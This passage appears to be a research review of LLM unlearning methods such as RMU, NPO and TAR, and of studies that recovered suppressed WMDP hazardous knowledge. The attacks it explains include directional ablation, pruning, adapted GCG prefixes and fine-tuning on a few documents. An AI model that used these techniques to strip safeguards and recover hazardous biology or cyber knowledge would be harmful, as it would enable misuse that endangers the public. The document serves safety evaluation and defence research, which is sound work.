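Earlier unlearning methods did far worse than RMU on Zephyr in the same evaluation. SCRUB, the most effective of them on biology, lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by about seven points. The model's score on a dialogue benchmark fell from 7.33 to 1.43 with SCRUB, but only to 7.10 with RMU.

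RMU lowered Zephyr's average MMLU score only slightly, but it caused large losses on subjects close to the hazardous ones. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security, though it fell only about five points on college biology. Li and colleagues reported this as a sign that RMU removes too much. The drop to chance on introductory virology was also an early hint that the model was probably reacting to the topic rather than to particular dangerous facts.

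Li and colleagues then looked for the missing knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer to a WMDP question from the model's activations. They trained the probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did little better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

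The other robustness test used GCG, the gradient search for a string of characters to append to a request. Li and colleagues reworded one question from the biology set and one from the cybersecurity set so that the original Yi 34B refused to answer. GCG got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

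The paper calls this a qualitative experiment, and two questions are too few to support a stronger conclusion. Even if GCG succeeded on 78% of such questions, it would fail on both of two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The paper's introduction nevertheless describes RMU as robust because adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge.

Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method CUT to Mistral 7B, the base model for Zephyr, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped changing. Its WMDP-Cyber performance recovered. Although this experiment used CUT, they concluded that RMU also does not prevent relearning once an attacker has the weights. They conceded that, since RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

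RMU's threat model covered closed models, which customers use, and can sometimes fine-tune, through a company's interface. The company can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result, so the customer never trains the unlearned model. Under that threat model, the fine-tuning experiment did not count against RMU.

### A large vector that swamps the later layers

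A few months after the first release, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the activations of the original Zephyr 7B with those of the RMU version that Li and colleagues had published. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply just after the layer RMU had targeted, and the RMU model's activations became much larger there. Arditi and Chughtai inferred that RMU mostly works by adding a large "junk" vector whenever the text looks hazardous. They describe their post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, as an informal note from a few days' work.

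If that is right, removing the junk should repair the model. Arditi and Chughtai tried this with directional ablation, the technique that had disabled refusal. They estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, each from the difference between the two models' average activations on hazardous prompts, and removed both together.

The model then wrote coherent sentences on hazardous topics again, though it did not always recover the facts. In one virology example, the original model had given a specific answer, while the ablated model replied fluently that no such thing was known. Ablation recovered about 71% of the difference between the RMU model and the original on WMDP-Bio, and about 45% on WMDP-Cyber.

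Arditi and Chughtai therefore divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, which disappears when the junk is removed, and a deeper part, which remains. Their title fits the biology result better than the cybersecurity one, where less than half of the lost score came back. They suspected that the deeper part came from neurons that RMU had repurposed. The training changes what a neuron adds to the activations but not which inputs activate it. A neuron that once contributed something useful on hazardous text may now contribute junk, and removing the junk does not restore the original contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

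The shallow part may also explain why the linear probes had failed. A model's knowledge is in its weights, but a probe reads activations, which contain only what the weights have computed for the current input. If junk stops the later layers from computing an answer, a probe will not find one in the activations, even if the weights that could produce it are intact. The probe results were therefore good evidence that the RMU model did not compute the answers when asked, but weak evidence that it had lost the ability to do so.

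One member of the WMDP team replied in the comments that the paper had focused on attackers who use a company's fine-tuning interface, and so had examined only probes and GCG. The same member was unsure whether RMU still counted as unlearning or was better described as a robust form of refusal. Another member noted that the original paper had already acknowledged that white-box attacks could work and had included an experiment showing it.

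### Recovering the score with ten documents

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the same published RMU model much more thoroughly. Their attacker can read and change the weights and activations, and also has the original model or a substitute for it. They acknowledge that this is more access than RMU's threat model allowed, but they granted it to find out whether the knowledge was still in the weights.

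In their measurements, the original Zephyr 7B scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and the RMU version scored 29.9%. They then fine-tuned the RMU model on ten texts from the WMDP team's unused collection of harmless biology papers. The WMDP team had excluded every forget-set paper from that collection and had used keywords to filter out the topics of the hazardous questions. After this training the model scored 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss, and its MMLU score fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set raised the WMDP-Bio score to 62.4%, and fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless biology texts restored it fully.

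Li and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning on the forget set restores the lost performance, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge. The new finding was that recovery takes little training and works even with texts only loosely related to the hazardous material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) independently found that a small set of loosely related texts, such as public medical articles, was enough to reverse unlearning and bring back harmful output.

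When an unlearned model answers correctly after fine-tuning, it may have learned the answers from the new text rather than retained them. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues criticize some unlearning tests for adding substantial new information to the model. Ten general biology papers could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions on other topics, but Łucki and colleagues also ran tests without further training, which avoid this problem.

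One attack was directional ablation with a separate direction for each layer. The directions came from comparing the RMU model with the original on hazardous questions. Ablation raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original (a difference of about four questions out of 1,273). Removing directions only at the three layers that RMU had edited also recovered all the lost accuracy, and removing one at a single layer raised it to 56.7%. Three directions can't store the answers to a biology test, so the answers must still have been in the RMU model's weights.

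On biology, most of what Arditi and Chughtai had described as a deeper part of RMU's effect was a limitation of their simpler attack. When Łucki and colleagues removed a single direction across all layers, as the earlier post had done, the model scored 54.2%, recovering about 70% of the lost score, very close to the post's figure. Removing a different direction at each layer recovered the rest. The same was true for cybersecurity, where layer-by-layer ablation raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

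An attacker might not have the original model, particularly if the developer released only the unlearned version. Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the RMU model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. This worked less well. The model reached 52.5% or 54.6% on WMDP-Bio, depending on the harmless text they used, and lost three to five points on MMLU.

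Łucki and colleagues also tested pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They pruned weights that mattered on hazardous text but not on MMLU. Pruning 0.9% of the weights raised the RMU model's score to 54.0%. Pruning adds no knowledge either, so this is further evidence that a small part of the model was suppressing answers that the rest could still produce.

### An input attack adapted to RMU

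Łucki and colleagues also returned to GCG, the attack that had failed in the first evaluation. GCG usually adds a string after the request. By then, an RMU model has already processed the hazardous words, which corrupt its activations for every token that follows. They instead placed the string before the request and searched for one that kept the model's activations close to those of the original model. The search used six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the RMU model got wrong. The resulting string raised accuracy on all of WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%, recovering about 70% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

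Łucki and colleagues warn that ordinary GCG can make noise-based unlearning look better than it is, because the noise disrupts the attacker's search. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with obfuscated gradients in image classifiers. The 2,500 failed steps in the first evaluation were therefore partly due to RMU's noise.

Adaptation also mattered in a simpler experiment. Łucki and colleagues altered the spelling of the WMDP questions at regular intervals, regardless of what the model was doing, and the RMU model's score did not change significantly. When they made similar alterations only where the activations showed RMU's interference, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model.

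Neither experiment shows that the attacker would get useful expert help. With some of the GCG strings, the RMU model could hold a conversation and answer WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that restored the most accuracy did not necessarily restore its ability to converse. A model can give the right letter the highest probability and still be unable to explain the answer, and someone planning an attack would need the explanation. The WMDP score still measures whether the knowledge is present, and the first evaluation used the same score as evidence that it was gone.

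### Unlearning compared with refusal training

To find out whether unlearning had any advantage over refusal, Łucki and colleagues trained two more versions of Zephyr 7B. They gave one refusal training restricted to WMDP's topics, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model to prefer one answer over another. They turned the WMDP texts into multiple-choice questions and trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer whenever the question was hazardous.

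The other used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the correct hazardous answers less likely without training the model to refuse instead. NPO is similar to running ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, but more stable. Early attempts still severely damaged the model, so Łucki and colleagues added a term that rewards correct answers to harmless questions.

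The table gives accuracy in per cent. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, no attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
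| Adapted input attack | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Before any attack, the model trained to refuse with DPO had the lowest WMDP-Bio score of the three. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a model has unlearned anything, since refusal training can produce it too. The comparison slightly favors DPO, because its training questions had the same multiple-choice form as the test. Łucki and colleagues also mention ECO, which had even better WMDP results than RMU. ECO detects hazardous prompts and corrupts them before they reach the model, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

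The format of the questions could also make a large difference to scores. One of the early DPO models, trained only on questions laid out as chat messages, scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio in that layout and 46.8% without it. A test that used only the chat layout would have missed many answers the model could still give.

RMU did better than the alternatives in two respects. It kept almost all of the model's general ability, while NPO lowered the MMLU score by six points and DPO by more than eight. Its hazardous knowledge was also the hardest to recover from the model's internal activations. The second row of the table shows results from the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer's activations as if they came from the last layer to see which answer ranks highest at that stage. This recovered almost nothing from the RMU model but a good deal from the refusal-trained one, whose best layer scored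 48.2% according to the table and 56% according to the paper's text. RMU did much better on either figure, which agrees with the WMDP team's own results from linear probes.

However, every attack in the table that changed the model or its input recovered more hazardous knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. RMU's effect depended on one large, regular disturbance in three layers, and an attacker who cancelled it recovered nearly all the knowledge. But when Łucki and colleagues computed the ablation directions without the original model, ablation brought the refusal-trained model to as much as 56.1%, compared with 54.6% for RMU.

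NPO resisted most of these attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it, but some of that resistance may reflect general damage. The NPO model started six points below the original on MMLU, and removing directions from it lowered its MMLU score further, to 45.6%. A model that is worse at answering questions in general will also recover less on WMDP. On cybersecurity, fine-tuning on five forget-set examples brought NPO and DPO to 40.0% each and RMU to 41.7%, so NPO lost most of its advantage. The original model scored only 42.6% there, and Łucki and colleagues caution that the smaller gap makes these results more volatile.

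Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from safety training, since both suppress knowledge that remains in the weights. But the suppression does not have to work through refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a later forum post, looked for a refusal direction in models edited with six unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO. The post's author could cleanly separate such a direction in only one model, which was made with a variant of RMU. Ablating it cut that model's refusals from 98% to 0%. In the standard RMU model, Łucki and colleagues removed the direction that RMU's training had introduced, so an attacker who reused a recipe for removing refusal might have missed it.

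### A wider threat model and a weak first test

The later experiments tested an attacker who can train the unlearned model. Li and colleagues had excluded this attacker from their threat model and reported that their method would fail against one, so the later results don't contradict theirs on this point. But for a developer who publishes the weights, they are much worse news than the original finding. An attacker might have given up if fine-tuning required a large body of hazardous texts, but it takes only ten ordinary biology papers, which anyone can find.

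Li and colleagues claimed that unlearning would keep people from misusing published models straight after downloading them. That more modest claim still holds, since the RMU model answers plain hazardous questions with gibberish. Unlearning protects against people who can't or won't spend a short time on fine-tuning.

Ablation and pruning also require the weights, so they don't show that a closed service running RMU would give its customers hazardous answers. They do refute the original paper's claim that RMU removes hazardous knowledge rather than merely hiding it, because that claim doesn't depend on who has access to the model. The original evaluation tried to test the claim with probes, which only observed the activations, whereas the later tests changed the activations or the weights.

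The adapted input attack shows most clearly that the first test was weak. GCG needs gradients, so Li and colleagues had already given their attacker white-box access when they ran it. Łucki and colleagues used the same kind of search, aimed it at the way RMU works, and measured the result on more than a thousand questions instead of two. Their attacker had one additional advantage, because the search was guided by the original model, which a company would not publish. Łucki and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model, but fine-tuning also requires the weights.

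For a closed service, the remaining question is whether prompts written without access to gradients can recover the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland tried black-box techniques, such as putting worked examples in the prompt, against RMU and an older method. Łucki and colleagues describe the result in one passage as moderate recovery and in another as a failure to elicit the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods on three model families with simple additions to the prompt. RMU held up, but one addition brought accuracy under another method, ELM, back to 57.3%. Because these attacks were straightforward, RMU's success against them is limited evidence that it is robust. Before either study appeared, human testers had used jailbreaks to extract hazardous information from a model protected with RMU.

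## Was the recovered knowledge hidden or taught again?

Fine-tuning on ten harmless biology papers restored most of the WMDP-Bio score that RMU had removed. Those papers are very unlikely to have contained many of the answers, but other fine-tuning tests may teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. In the extreme case, a model fine-tuned on all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and their answers would score well even if it had known no biology before.

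A larger collection of text is more likely to contain some of the answers, so a tester who wants to retrain a model for longer than the ten-paper test did needs another way to keep them out.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed that fact, the weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned, and then unlearned, the date 1949. In symbols,

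I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and Y is the answer to the question. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and apply unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and give the attacker only T. After the attacker retrains the model on T, they test it on V.

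Suppose T includes the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and V includes the year Pac-Man came out. Learning that the first is 1975 does not help anyone work out the second. If retraining on T makes the model answer 1980 for Pac-Man, that answer was probably already in the weights, and retraining only undid whatever was suppressing it.

Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining both models controls for any benefit from practising the question format. If V had 157 four-option questions, and after retraining the original model got 120 right and the unlearned model 108, the recovery rate would be 108/120, or 90%. A model that knew nothing would still guess about 39 correctly, for a rate of 33%. Counting only correct answers beyond those 39, the unlearned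 model would have recovered 69 out of 81, or 85%.

They used four sets of questions:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU, regrouped into ten categories with little in common, so that retraining on four of them should not help with a fifth
- a reduced WMDP, cut from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill
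- random birth years for random names, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, which were RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The main results use only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. Each attack retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157.

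For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining still restored the model's knowledge of the years in which historical events happened. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy on the RMU version of Zephyr 7B that Li and colleagues had published, the same model used in the ten-paper test.

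On the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model fine-tuned on the birthdays should answer nearly all of them correctly, in which case guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%. These two methods had therefore left little knowledge for the attack to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, which are common in unlearning research, may make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

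Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check directly for leakage, by retraining a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out names was 31.2%, which is close to chance for the best of several runs. The check matters because small flaws in a dataset can change the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and the attack recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods other than RMU.

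A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a fact is gone. Retraining on T exposes V only if the unlearning method hid both in a similar way, so a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test. Deeb and Roger built a harder case by training a model to conceal some people's birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning cut its accuracy on the concealed birthdays to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

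### How much information the attack adds

Feng and colleagues make the case against fine-tuning tests in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They turned TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark built around 200 invented authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and tested Phi-1.5 on them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these invented authors. Yet after they fine-tuned it on between 100 and 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the rest improved markedly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so a model can seem to recover knowledge it never had on such a benchmark.

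Deeb and Roger ran the same check on their birthdays dataset and got the opposite result. Whether retraining leaks answers depends on the dataset, so each dataset needs its own control.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about the adapted input attack on RMU, which placed an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Recording the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4, or about 1,430 bits. The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers it seemed to draw out of the model.

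The string is unlikely to have contained the answers. The search for it used only six questions, and those six don't reveal the answers to the other 1,267. Feng and colleagues tried to show that a string can give a model new knowledge in practice. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. Adding the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence for their claim, but the string may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, or guess better. Optimising a second string on a model that had not seen the test would have helped to separate these explanations.

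The objection does not apply to directional ablation, which recovered all of RMU's lost biology score without any training or added text. It applies only weakly to the historical years in Deeb and Roger's test, where the four answer options are nearby dates that offer few clues. The conclusion that RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the weights therefore still holds, though the input attack's figure of 54% is less certain.

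### What a multiple-choice score measures

Feng and colleagues also object that the result depends on how the model has to answer. The usual WMDP score compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Alternatives are to compare the probabilities of the answers' full text or to have the model write an answer. With the adapted input attack, the RMU model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when it had to write. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks restored the original model's accuracy by letter but not by text, especially for models unlearned with NPO, the method that makes correct hazardous answers less likely.

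RMU looks better when the model has to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues measured this with the adversarial compression ratio, which here is the length of the correct answer divided by the length of the shortest added string that makes the model write that answer exactly. A higher ratio means the answer is easier to extract. On 100 biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr 7B, 1.58 for the NPO model and 1.25 for the RMU model. On chemistry, which neither model had unlearned, RMU left the median unchanged at 1.67.

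These results are further reason to doubt that a recovered score means an attacker gets useful help, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone. Even the RMU model's median ratio is above 1, so for a typical question, a string shorter than the answer was enough to extract it.

A model can answer some WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options, and all three were right on 405 of the questions, almost a third of the test. An attack that brings an unlearned model back to 46% may therefore have restored only its ability to guess. The 61.6% reached in the ten-paper test is harder to explain this way, though part of the original model's 64.4% presumably came from guessing too.

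A multiple-choice score also gives little information about whether a model would refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, the models refused some questions, and Llama refused some in most of its ten attempts. With the options and an instruction to reply with a letter, the models almost never refused, and their accuracy on the questions they had usually refused was about the same as on the rest.

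The instruction to reply with only a letter was responsible, not the answer options. Epifantsev and colleagues studied questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly by letter. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals did. With the options alone, that probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05.

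Llama's activations changed in a similar way. On questions it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when no options were given. In the letter format, the similarity fell to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Disabling the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters slightly raised the probability of refusal, from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had no such effect. The evidence for Qwen was weaker, and disabling its heads did not restore refusal.

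This mostly helps a test of unlearning, because a model's ordinary refusals will rarely lower its score. The exception is a model trained to refuse in the test's own format, like the refusal-trained version of Zephyr 7B. Epifantsev and colleagues showed that a model can score high on WMDP and still refuse the same questions in conversation. They did not test unlearned models, so their result does not show how a model unlearned with RMU behaves when it has to answer with a letter.

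### Filtering the pretraining data

If unlearning mostly hides what a model has learned, a developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their filter flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in a short final stage it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

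The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 25% in every column. The first column leaves out the 405 questions that models could answer without seeing the question itself. The second column scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its text.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, by letter | WMDP-Bio, by text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
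| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

By text, the filtered models were at or near chance. They still beat chance by letter, perhaps because some shortcuts or general biology remained.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP team's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. They report that the filtered models resisted this substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This attack is clearly an attempt to teach the models knowledge they lack, because the forget set includes the papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and the filter had kept this kind of material out of the pretraining data.

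The filtered models also provide a rough control for the ten-paper test. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text left their hazardous-biology scores unchanged. Training one of them on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened for the flagged terms, raised its score by two points, about as much as the unfiltered model gained. The Zephyr model treated with RMU gained almost 32 points from ten papers. The models, question sets and training texts differ, and a proper control would run the ten-paper attack on a filtered model. But if a model without the knowledge gains so little from so much practice, ten papers on other topics are very unlikely to have taught Zephyr the answers.

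Filtering has limits as a defence. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, since an attacker who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle for attackers, and cite the more than $200,000 it took to create WMDP. That sum also paid for writing the questions, so it probably overstates what an attacker would spend. Filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

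Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart and was easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that a model needs exact facts to explain a laboratory method, and that only a small set of documents contains those facts, but that it can be abusive or compliant without them.

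### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before a model is trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead start from a trained model and use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Developers already use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models.

Their first experiment shows why good behaviour is weak evidence of removal. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a student with random starting weights to match the oracle. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle, while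 the student learned at about the oracle's pace. The three had behaved alike beforehand and had the same fine-tuning, so the faster learning must have come from something left in the weights. A second experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same pattern.

Developers have no oracle for hazardous biology, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning instead. They tried RMU, gradient difference and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one slowed relearning in every case, and sometimes made it almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave a weaker result on arithmetic, where it had also damaged skills the model was supposed to keep.

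Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to 0.6. A larger α makes the forgotten skill harder to relearn but takes more computing to repair. At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision on every document.

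The result on WMDP was weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, with the mild setting in the example above, and tested it against seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. The method made both RMU and the uncertainty method harder to reverse in biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only as much text as 0.015% of the model's original training data. They may be right, but the close match with filtering came from removing Korean and arithmetic from small models built for the purpose, and half of the training data in the Korean experiment was in Korean. Hazardous biology makes up a far smaller share of an ordinary model's training data and overlaps with biology that the developer wants to keep.

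## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

An attacker who downloads an unlearned model can restore most of its hazardous knowledge with a little fine-tuning. Developers design tamper-resistant safeguards to survive such changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. In the paper's tests, a Llama 3 8B model protected with TAR averaged 35.2% on the WMDP biology questions after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9% for one protected with RMU. Other researchers repeated some of the attacks with different random seeds and raised the TAR model's score above 60%.

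### How TAR simulates an attacker

TAR starts by adding an ordinary safeguard to the model. For hazardous knowledge, this is a method similar to RMU that pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, with a different vector for each token. By itself, this safeguard lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It repeats the following steps 750 times:

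1. Start from the current weights and fine-tune them for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one update of the weights on a batch of examples. Some simulated attacks use only hazardous text, and others use harmless text first.
2. At several points during the simulated attack, measure how far the safeguard has held, using hazardous text that the attack did not train on.
3. Calculate how the attacked weights would have to change to make the safeguard hold better.
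4. Discard the attacked weights and apply that change to the original ones, along with a change that preserves performance on harmless text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard has held. L_retain penalises worse predictions on harmless text and changes to the activations there, much like the retain loss in RMU. The two λs set the balance, and for biology Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance loss four times the weight of the retain loss.

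TAR simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as if it added a fixed amount to each weight, rather than tracing how a change to the original weights would alter all 64 steps of the attack. Suppose a weight is 2.0 and the simulated attack lowers it to 1.4. If the gradient of L_TR at 1.4 is 0.5 and the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) is 0.1, TAR changes the original weight to 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. This example leaves out the λs.

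The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. An earlier approach tried to keep the attacker's own training loss high. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the model then learned to make this loss jump in the first few steps of an attack, while it stayed low in later ones. They used entropy instead, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which means the model is guessing at random. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.8. Rewarding high entropy after the simulated attack kept the attacker's loss high at every step of it.

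### The first tests of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. They did not consider jailbreak prompts. They ran 26 different attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards, varying the training text, training algorithm, learning rate and batch size. They ran each attack three times and averaged the results. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where guessing would score 25%.

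| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before attack | RMU, after | TAR, before attack | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks were strong enough to undo most of RMU's effect, so TAR's low scores were not simply due to weak attacks. But TAR lowered the model's average score on the retained MMLU subjects by 10.6 points, compared with about one point for RMU. Averaging across attacks also understates the risk, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR did not consistently resist low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, or fine-tuning at some learning rates that were not used in TAR's training.

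An experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows how much TAR depends on the attacks it simulates. When they left out simulated attacks that combine harmless and hazardous text, real attacks of that kind brought the biology score to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when they included them. They present this as proof that developers can patch particular weaknesses, but it equally suggests that TAR may be vulnerable to attacks that developers did not think to include.

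They also made a version of TAR for refusal, which trains the model to prefer refusals even after a simulated attack. Its results were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, with an attack success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

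These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The original version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000.

### Random seeds and ordinary training choices

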